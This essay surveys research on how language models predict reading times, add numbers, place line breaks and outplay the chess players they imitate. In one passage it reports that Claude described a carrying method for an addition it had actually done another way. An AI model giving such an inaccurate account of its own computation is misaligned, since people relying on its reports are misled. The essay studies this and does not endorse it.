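A second study by the same two researchers, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training data. It tested copies of eight models, saved at different points as they trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Most of the models predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens, and further training made their predictions worse. Size made no consistent difference at that peak, but later training moved the larger models further from human readers, so by the end they predicted reading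 times less accurately than the smaller ones.

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that this happened because models now predict text much better than readers do. They attribute the models' advantage to two kinds of memory, the first of which is long-term. A typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens and forgets much less of them. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't.

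The second is short-term memory. A model can look back at every earlier word in its context, so it can recall a minor character from a Russian novel hundreds of pages later. In experiments with repeated passages, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predicted them less accurately. These experiments are some of the best support for Oh and Linzen because they compare predictions directly. Oh and Linzen describe the reading-time evidence as observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

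Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose another explanation, that reading times follow very simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it comes after the word before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 short passages, simple counts of single words and pairs matched reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. Language models also matched reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions most resembled such simple counts.

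This may be because readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, while the brain response associated with retrieving its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. Their eyes may therefore have to move on before they have fully taken in the preceding words. If so, reading times reflect only a quick, shallow part of human prediction, and a model's poor match with them doesn't show that it predicts better than people can.

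Other results complicate the memory account. Several studies found that models fit reading times better when they are given less of the earlier text, as Oh and Linzen would expect. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports a worse fit for models whose memory fades as people's does. And according to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), Kuribayashi and others found that predictions read from a model's middle layers match human reading better than its final output does. That analysis picked the best layer for each set of data, which makes the match look closer, but large models may compute more human-like predictions before they reach their final one.

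Readers may slow down partly for reasons other than prediction. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people first think the hiker found a dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". The US National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes a study in which people spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading after such a surprise. The largest increase predicted from any model's probabilities was 29 milliseconds. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model may keep both interpretations open, so it has less to revise. Another possibility is that reinterpreting a sentence takes people time regardless of how surprising the word was.

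The reading studies show that models' predictions have moved away from those of readers, but don't by themselves show that the models' predictions are better. That conclusion still rests mostly on the guessing games.

### Winning without writing well

The models that won these games were poor by most other standards. People wrote more coherently than GPT-2, and some people beat the models of the time on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor uses much of its capacity to predict details of phrasing that don't matter to readers, such as whether a certain kind of author tends to write "earned" or "deserved".

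Barnett objected to calling such models superhuman at language. He argued that people would call a robot trained to imitate tennis players human-level when it could play as well as a person, even if it had long been better than anyone at predicting a player's next muscle movement. He preferred to ask whether judges could tell a model's long passages from human ones. Another commenter replied that no model could be superhuman by this standard, because nothing can be better than people at producing what people produce.

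A prediction score has no such ceiling, but it can't show a novel strategy either. A model that put most of its probability on a better argument than the one the author made would have a higher loss on that passage.

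## How language models add numbers

Addition is a good task for studying how a model works internally, because schools teach the human method in explicit steps and every answer is easy to check. A model that adds in columns and carries has probably learned the method described in its training text, while a model that adds some other way has learned a method that the text doesn't spell out.

### Adding on a circle

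The best-understood case is a tiny network that learned an unusual kind of addition. Most language models are transformers, and in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer only to predict the answer to sums modulo 113, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody gave the network the rules of addition. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

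The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but most of the others wrong, so it had memorised the training pairs. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

The method it had learned is easiest to see with the last digit of an ordinary sum, which is the sum modulo 10. If the ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, with 0 at 0 degrees, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees. The digit at 180 degrees is 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

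The network can't simply add two angles, because it stores each position as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. It combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the circle of digits, 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 9 is at (0.81, −0.59). The formulas give (−1, 0) after rounding, which is the point at 180 degrees.

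To choose an answer, the network scores each of the 113 candidates by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed point. On one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, a very thin margin. The network therefore uses five circles with the numbers in different orders, so that only the right answer scores highly on all five. On one of them, adding 1 moves 14/113 of a turn, so two numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other. On another, adding 1 moves 35/113 of a turn, and the same two numbers are almost opposite.

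Nanda and colleagues checked this account by inspecting the network and by changing it. Of its 512 neurons (the units in its main processing layer), 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single circle. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers deleted the ten directions that carry the five pairs of coordinates, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same chance.

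Once this network had memorised its examples, it could barely reduce its prediction error on them any further. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large weights, then drove it towards the general method. Without this or a similar penalty, the network never made the switch. With enough training pairs, however, the delay before the switch disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely followed a mechanism as it forms.

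### Circles in models trained on text

A circle is a natural way to represent numbers in a task that wraps round at 113. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, and it appears only occasionally in a language model's training text. Even so, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar structures in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers. Fourier features are parts of a model's internal state that rise and fall in regular waves as a number increases. A wave with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with a period of 10 tracks the last digit. A wave with a period of several hundred changes slowly, so it indicates rough size.

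The researchers first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then got 99.74% of new sums right. When it added 15 and 93, some layers raised the scores of all the numbers near the answer, 108. Others raised the scores of every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. One of these layers, for example, favoured all even numbers. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers were often within 10 of the right one but seldom exact.

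Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones. Accuracy fell to 6% without the slow waves and to 27% without the fast ones. The mistakes were also consistent with the explanation. When the researchers removed fast waves from the transformer's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, answers were wrong by less than 6. When they removed slow waves from the MLP layers, which process that information, answers were wrong by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the correct last digit.

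Two comparisons suggest that this wave-based method came from pretraining on ordinary text, not from fine-tuning on sums. GPT-J and Phi-2, which the researchers didn't fine-tune, showed the same waves when given four worked examples, and most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. When the researchers trained the GPT-2-XL architecture on sums alone, with no pretraining, it reached 94.44% accuracy and didn't develop the waves. A smaller version trained the same way reached 54%, but it got every test sum right when the researchers gave it a pretrained model's number representations and kept them fixed.

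Several of the same researchers later asked where the waves come from. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every type of language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in web text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The waves alone are therefore weak evidence that a model can do anything with numbers. A stricter test is whether a simple classifier can read a number's last digit from the model's representation of it. The classifier could do this for a transformer trained on ten billion tokens of web text, but not for an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger.

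Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. The waves still appeared, but the classifier did no better than chance. A model seems to need training text in which numbers appear with the words and other numbers that belong with them. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including Zhou's and Nanda's, for inferring too much from waves. The criticism doesn't apply to the experiments in which those researchers removed waves and found that the answers changed.

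Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without training them further: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, these scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. The researchers describe each model's representation of a number as a helix, a circle stretched out along a line. The position along the line gives the size, and four circles give the number's place in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. One coordinate for the line and two for each circle make nine in all. (Curved representations also turn up where a model has to count characters.)

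In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state at that number with the nine-coordinate helix for the right one. At the best layer, this moved the model towards the right answer 86% as strongly as copying in the complete state from a run with the right number. When they used a smooth curve without circles instead of the helix, the effect was 37% as strong as copying the complete state.

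In GPT-J, attention layers copy the two helices to the "=" sign, the next few MLP layers build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix and set all the other neurons to their average values. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

But they say they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They only suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, so the paper's title goes a little beyond its evidence. The helix for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama, which was by far the best of the three models at adding.

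### What Claude does with 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The method breaks the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to some recognisable property of the text, and maps which features activate which others.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On the first path, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The second path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry, because the rough estimate supplies the tens digit. That estimate can be off by several units without changing the result.

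Anthropic's researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features and the same two paths as before, so the model had described a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by predicting explanations people had written, which describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards right answers. That process didn't require the weights to follow the written explanation, or give the model a description of what they do. The example shows that a model's account of its own method can be fluent, mathematically correct and still wrong about the model, though one example can't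 show how often this happens. Anyone relying on such an account therefore needs separate evidence from inside the model.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted 5,598 pieces of models' written reasoning about four-digit and six-digit sums, and found steps that explicitly add a carry from an earlier column. A model reads what it has already written when it produces the next step, so a carry written during the working can affect the answer, unlike the carry in Claude's explanation, which came after the answer.

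Claude 3.5 Haiku has had post-training, so the trace doesn't show that prediction alone taught it to add this way. That is more plausible, though, because the feature for 6 + 9 also activates on text that contains no written sums. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and so ends at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960, which puts volume 36 in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Addition, like division, therefore helps to predict much more than worked sums, including bibliographies, whose writers don't think of the year as a sum.

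### One method or many rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less tidy conclusion from some of the same models. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, none of them fine-tuned. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, rather than following a single algorithm or memorising every sum.

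In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the right answers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron active for 226 − 68 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, or on how large it is. No single rule gives 158, but 158 gains the most from all of them together. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

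The researchers tested the account by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other sums. Slightly more rules applied when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, but they together supported the right answer less strongly. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied. In saved copies of Pythia from different points in training, the rules built up gradually, and the researchers found no sign that these had replaced an earlier method.

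Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features real but only part of the explanation. The two accounts overlap, since a rule about even numbers is also a wave with a period of 2, and a rule about results between 150 and 180 indicates rough size. Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are an unrelated collection or parts of one organised calculation.

The best test so far suggests that language models add in an organised way, at least for small numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B that do much of its adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When the researchers instead switched off the rest of the layer, about 99.8% of its neurons, accuracy was still 86%.

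The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period from 2 to 100. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on the group's circle, and the arrows add up to one that points at the right remainder. A single neuron can look exactly like one of Nikankin's rules. For instance, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. When the researchers switched off this neuron and its counterpart for even sums, probability moved to the numbers next to the answer, which have the opposite parity.

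The same neurons work on questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model represents the months as a circle, but it doesn't count around that circle to answer. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. To show this, Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". A collection of unrelated rules would be unlikely to transfer this way. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) used a simpler method and recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

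This evidence covers only one layer of one model, working on small numbers. Llama reads any number up to 999 as a single token, whereas the school method depends on splitting numbers into digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may add differently. A single model may also use more than one method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a Gemini Pro model's errors varied erratically as the numbers got longer. The errors became regular when the prompt made the model work through the digits by a fixed procedure, and the study suggests that the model had been using different algorithms for different lengths.

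### Longer numbers

A general algorithm such as carrying should be most useful for long sums, because it works for any number of digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the carry into each digit before it has written the digits to its right. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number.

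In 4,498 + 3,501, the columns to the right of the thousands each add up to 9, so the quantity is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999. The correct carry is 0, but if a little noise pushes the estimate past 1, the answer becomes 8,999 instead of 7,999. Errors in the experiment did cluster where the quantity was close to a whole number, and the wrong answers were typically off by 1 in a single digit. Someone adding on paper from right to left works out each carry as exactly 0 or 1, so near-carries don't arise.

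*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training can improve how a model represents last digits while its accuracy still collapses on numbers longer than those it trained on. The study can't fully separate trouble reading long numbers from trouble adding them. But together with Wen's results, it supports Nikankin's view that these models haven't learned the kind of procedure that a child can extend to numbers of any length, though what they have learned may be well organised for small numbers.

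### How different is this from the way people add?

Claude's method of adding is plainly different from the columns and carries in a school textbook, but it is closer to what people do in their heads. Many adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. Like Claude, they have memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, and they can estimate sizes. When *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) tested a model on whether the sum of two numbers exceeds a third, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number became closer. Preschool children show a similar pattern before they can add exactly.

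Some models may do something like column addition. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and others found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, including in models that read three digits as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal notation is itself a kind of helix, since the last digit repeats every 10 and the last two digits every 100.

Even so, people aren't known to add by estimating the sum and calculating remainders in parallel, then combining the two without a carry. The circles are even less familiar, although their mathematics is centuries old. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) compares the small network's method, which researchers call the Clock, to the way people read a clock face. It describes the Pizza, another method that some small networks learn, as unfamiliar but interpretable. Researchers are more likely to recognise a method if they already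 know the mathematics, so these findings may understate how strange the rest of the computation is. Nikankin and colleagues defined their rules by what people could identify. When they looked at some of the important neurons that matched none of these rules, they saw no clear pattern. Addition is therefore good evidence of a non-human method, at least compared with the methods people can describe.

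These studies don't show that the models add better than people. None of them tested people on the same sums, and GPT-J got about one in five two-digit sums wrong. None of the models produced a novel strategy either. The small network came closest, because its training examples contained only numbers and answers, so it can't have copied the trigonometry from anyone. But the trigonometry stays inside the network, and its output is the same number that anyone adding correctly would write.

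## How a language model decides where a line should end

Much of the text that models train on, such as source code, old emails, scanned articles and court rulings, has lines wrapped at a fixed width. Each line ends with a line-break character, which the model has to predict like any other token. To do this, it has to work out numbers that aren't in the text, unlike in a sum, where the text includes the numbers to be added.

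### What the model has to work out

Word-wrapping software starts a new line when the next word won't fit on the current one. Suppose a line can hold 40 characters and already has 34. If the next word is "planets", it needs eight more, seven for the letters and one for a space. That would make 42, so the software starts a new line. "Moons" would need six and just fit. Someone writing by hand can see how much room is left, and someone typing can let the software break the lines. A language model receives only a list of numbers that stand for tokens, and nothing in the number for "planets" shows that the word has seven letters.

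The text doesn't include the width either. For example, when the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", would have made it 42. The width must therefore be between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, which leaves only 40 and 41. The fourth line has 37, and the next word, "men", would have made it 41, so the width must be 40.

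The model also has to predict the next word before it can tell whether that word fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tested this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025), using a passage wrapped at 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which would overrun the line by one character. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits. To place the line break correctly in both versions, the model has to know which element has each atomic number.

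Software already wraps text perfectly, so getting every line break right doesn't show that a model has found a novel strategy. The task is still useful because people don't write down how to wrap text from a list of tokens. The model therefore can't have copied its method from an explanation, as it might have copied column addition.

### Counting on a curve

Gurnee's team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model Anthropic had earlier studied to trace how it adds numbers. The model's count comes mainly from attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each draw on certain earlier tokens.

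Several heads in the first layer help count the characters since the last line break. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends only to the break, and its output corresponds to a count of 5 to 20 characters. About eight tokens into the line, the break is out of its range, and its default estimate becomes 40 characters, which it lowers if the recent tokens were short and raises if they were long. Other heads do the same over different distances. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

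After the second layer, the count that the researchers could read from the model was still typically off by about five characters, though it becomes more accurate in later layers. In effect, the model therefore multiplies the number of tokens by an average length and then corrects the result, rather than counting letters one at a time.

To see how the model stores the character count, the researchers averaged its internal state for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a curve shaped rather like a coiled spring, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Ten features are each active on one stretch of this curve, and neighbouring stretches overlap. One feature is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. The stretches get longer towards the end of the line, so the count is less precise there.

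A curve is a compromise between two simpler designs. The model could give every count its own dimension, but that would take 150 dimensions. It could instead store the count as a single quantity that grows along the line, but then neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart unless the quantity covered a very large range.

### Finding the space left

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the width. The model stores the width of earlier lines at their line-break tokens, on a similar curve. A head calculates how strongly to attend to an earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding the products. If the count and the width were single numbers, this score would be their product. With 34 characters used, a width of 150 would then score higher than a width of 40, although only the 40-character line would be nearly full.

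Arrows of equal length avoid this problem because their score depends on the angle between them and is highest when they point the same way. In a simplified version with a single circle, let each character be worth 2 degrees. A count of 34 is then at 68 degrees and a width of 40 is at 80. A head that turns every count forward by 12 degrees lines up these two, and also lines up a count of 94 with a width of 100, so it detects when six characters remain, whatever the width.

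Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the model's curves for character count and line width. Before the rotation, even the best-matched counts and widths pointed in only loosely similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. After the rotation in one of these heads, each count lined up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width.

On the simplified circle, the score has a broad peak, falling only from 1 with 6 characters left to 0.88 with 20. The real curve bends more sharply in its extra dimensions, and the model uses several heads that turn it by different amounts. One head gives nearly the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

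The length of the likely next word enters the computation about nine tenths of the way through the model. There, the space left and the length of that word vary in directions almost at right angles, so they can serve as the axes of a graph on which a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. In the first example, the space left is 6 and "planets" needs 8, so the point falls on the line-break side. The researchers tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where a line ended and one where it didn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from wrong guesses about the next word.

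This still falls short of an ideal predictor, which would move the probability of every word too long to fit to the line break. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and the two differed by more than this shift would produce.

### Changing the count from outside

To test whether these patterns affect the model's output, the researchers deleted the dimensions that hold the count. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the count in the aluminium passage with the average state for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Replacing the model's estimate of the space left also changed the prediction.

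The researchers then looked for text that would make the model miscount. Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@". In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks the start of a new section, where it can make sense to restart the count. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium passage without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as the previous line break, and a line break was no longer the model's top prediction.

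The researchers tried 180 two-character strings, and most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly strings used in code or as separators, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower it more. The researchers compare this effect to optical illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, but don't claim the causes are the same. The result is good evidence for their account because they used what they had learned about the heads to find an error that nobody would have guessed from the model's normal output.

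### Did the model learn this from prediction?

Because Claude 3.5 Haiku has had post-training, this study, like the one on addition, can't show by itself that prediction alone produced the mechanism.

Next-token training does, however, reward counting the characters in a line. With lines of 80 characters and tokens that average 4.5, about one token in 19 is a line break, so counting is useful far more often than factoring. Even a rough count lowers the loss, and each improvement lowers it a little more. The count also helps predict the word after the break. The first line of the Gettysburg Address leaves six characters unused, so the next word must have at least six letters, since a space and a shorter word would have fitted. Haiku has features that represent how much space was left when a line ended.

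Very small base models seem to learn the skill too. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and sorted them into 400 groups by how each token would change the model's weights in training. Gurnee and colleagues point out that one group consisted of line breaks in fixed-width text.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested more models on text wrapped at 150 characters. Pythia-410m, a base model, predicted 63.8% of the line breaks, while GPT-2-XL, which has more than three times as many weights, predicted 19.7%. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than size. The better models represented the character count as a smooth, spring-like curve, while GPT-2's curve was less regular. The layers where the count was clearest came later in these models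 than in Haiku, so the models may build it somewhat differently.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) showed that a base model uses such a curve. Deleting three dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B made its line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random dimensions made no difference. The intact model wasn't especially good at the task, with an average error of 13.5 characters on lines of up to 300.

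The researchers then trained the model to make its curve more regular, without giving it the correct positions of the line breaks, and its error fell to 7.3 characters. But copying the improved curve into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the curve is only part of the mechanism, and the training must have changed another part too.

The most direct evidence about training comes from *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, in which Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text. The curve formed when the model began to predict accurately. Deleting the count had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve took shape. The model had no other training, so training it to predict was enough to produce the curve.

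Models also use this kind of curve outside wrapped text. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three heads in a post-trained Llama model that compare the current position with a target length, using the same geometry as Haiku. The heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, among other things. But models don't represent every ordered quantity this way. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports that three smaller models had simple curves for table columns and bracket nesting depth, but no orderly curve for the size of numbers.

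### Is the method foreign to the brain?

The model determines where a line should end by turning one six-dimensional curve against another. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this odd geometry with the brain's. People fitting words onto a birthday card aren't aware of turning curves, but the essay's author, the blogger Scott Alexander, thinks human thought probably involves something "at least as weird".

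Alexander has in mind research on grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found that the combined activity of these cells has the shape of a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found the torus even in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still. It also found a circular pattern in boundary vector cells, which respond to nearby edges. This second finding is closer to the line-break task, which also involves a position along a line and the distance to its end.

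Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's counting features to place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. They also compare the way the features get coarser at higher counts to how people perceive numbers.

These parallels make it harder to call curved representations non-human, but they don't show that people use them to fit words on a line. The recordings come from animals navigating. A shared shape is also weak evidence of a shared method. Gurnee's team got similar rippling curves by simulating points that attracted their neighbours and repelled all the others, so the shape may arise wherever a system packs many ordered values into a few dimensions.

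The clearest difference between Haiku and a person is that the person can see the gap at the end of the line. For a fairer test, experimenters could show people one word at a time in the middle of a screen, tell them where the earlier lines had ended, and ask whether the next word would fit. People who counted letters would be slow but about equally accurate on long and short lines. If they estimated, their errors should grow with the length of the line, as Llama's do.

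Different methods could still produce similar errors, so the test would also need brain recordings from people doing this task and from people writing towards a visible margin. The recordings would need to show whether the brain represents the position and the width on matching curves, and whether its response to the remaining space comes from lining up those curves. If both are true, Haiku's method would differ from the human one only in starting from tokens.

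## Chess and Go: playing better than the players imitated

Chess leaves room for a model to find its own strategy, unlike adding numbers or deciding where to break a line, which have only one right answer. A player chooses among about 35 legal moves at each turn, and the result of the game shows who chose better. Players also record their games in a short notation, so a model can learn to play purely by predicting text.

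### Learning from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that learns only by imitating players can beat all of them. They used human games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site where a player's rating rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 500 above an opponent can expect to take about 95% of the points from their games.

The researchers trained three models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model had 50 million weights, less than half as many as GPT-2 small. It read a game as a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" and predicted it one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result but no ratings. The models received neither the rules nor a board, so they had to infer the position from the moves so far, like a person playing blindfold.

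To find opponents of known strength for the models, the researchers had three levels of the chess engine Stockfish play on Lichess against the Maia bots, programs trained to play like people in a certain rating range. This put the levels at ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140. Each model then played 100 games against each level. It had five attempts per turn to produce a legal move and lost the game if all five failed.

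When the models nearly always played their top prediction, the ones trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500. When the models instead picked moves with the probabilities they had learned, none did better than the best players in its training data.

A rating of 1500 is an amateur rating, so the first two models outperformed only the people they had learned from. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere rates the first model at about 1450. The models also never played the people in their data, so the comparison depends on two rounds of games between programs. The improvement from favouring the top prediction doesn't depend on those ratings, because the models faced the same opponents at every setting.

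### How temperature turns imitation into a vote

The setting that made the difference is the temperature. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. Suppose a model gives one move a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. At a temperature of 0.5, the first move rises to 57% and the others fall to 14%. At 0.1, the first move has 99.7%. A temperature of 2 has the opposite effect and lowers the first move to 32%. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. (Their proofs use a slightly different formula, but it gives the same result as the temperature approaches zero.)

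Those four probabilities could come from three players who face the same position. Each player plays the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that the other two never make. If the training data contains equally many games from each player, the right move makes up 40% of the moves played in this position and each blunder makes up 20%. A perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 therefore plays the right move 40% of the time, as often as each player does.

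If the players differ in skill, the imitator does worse than the best of them. With success rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, it would still be right only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of players, as long as each is equally likely to have supplied any example. The imitator's expected score is the average of the players' scores:

R(imitator) = (1/k) × Σ R(player i), summed over the k players,

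and an average can't be higher than its largest member.

At a temperature near zero, the program always plays the most likely move, which in this example is always the right one. None of the three players can do that. The right move is the most likely, at 40%, because the players' different mistakes split the other 60%. The researchers prove that if always playing the most likely move beats the best player, then so does playing at any temperature below some threshold.

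The vote also works with a single player. If someone sees the best move but sometimes plays a random one, the best move is still the most common one in their games, and a model trained on those games can outplay them. A model can also combine the strengths of different players. If one player understands endgames but plays openings at random, and another does the reverse, the random moves are spread across many options, so the sound moves win the vote in both parts of the game.

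But the players have to make different mistakes. If all three made the same blunder 60% of the time, the most likely move would always be the blunder, and lowering the temperature would reduce the model's success rate from 40% to zero.

Lowering the temperature also can't produce a move that nobody plays, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A real model gives every move at least a tiny probability, but a lower temperature makes unlikely moves even less likely. If only one player in a thousand sees a brilliant sacrifice, a low temperature suppresses it along with the blunders. Raising the temperature would make the sacrifice more likely, but also many bad moves.

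### Where the rating points came from

To see how a lower temperature helped, the researchers analysed 100 games that the first model played against the weakest Stockfish level at near-zero temperature. They compared each move with 100 alternatives from the same model at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. On average, the lower temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

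The improvement came mostly from large gains in a few positions. In one, Black had to move a rook to a particular square or lose a lot of material, and lowering the temperature concentrated the model's probability on that move. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly for a while and then making one serious mistake. If different players make these mistakes in different positions, a vote on each move would avoid most of them.

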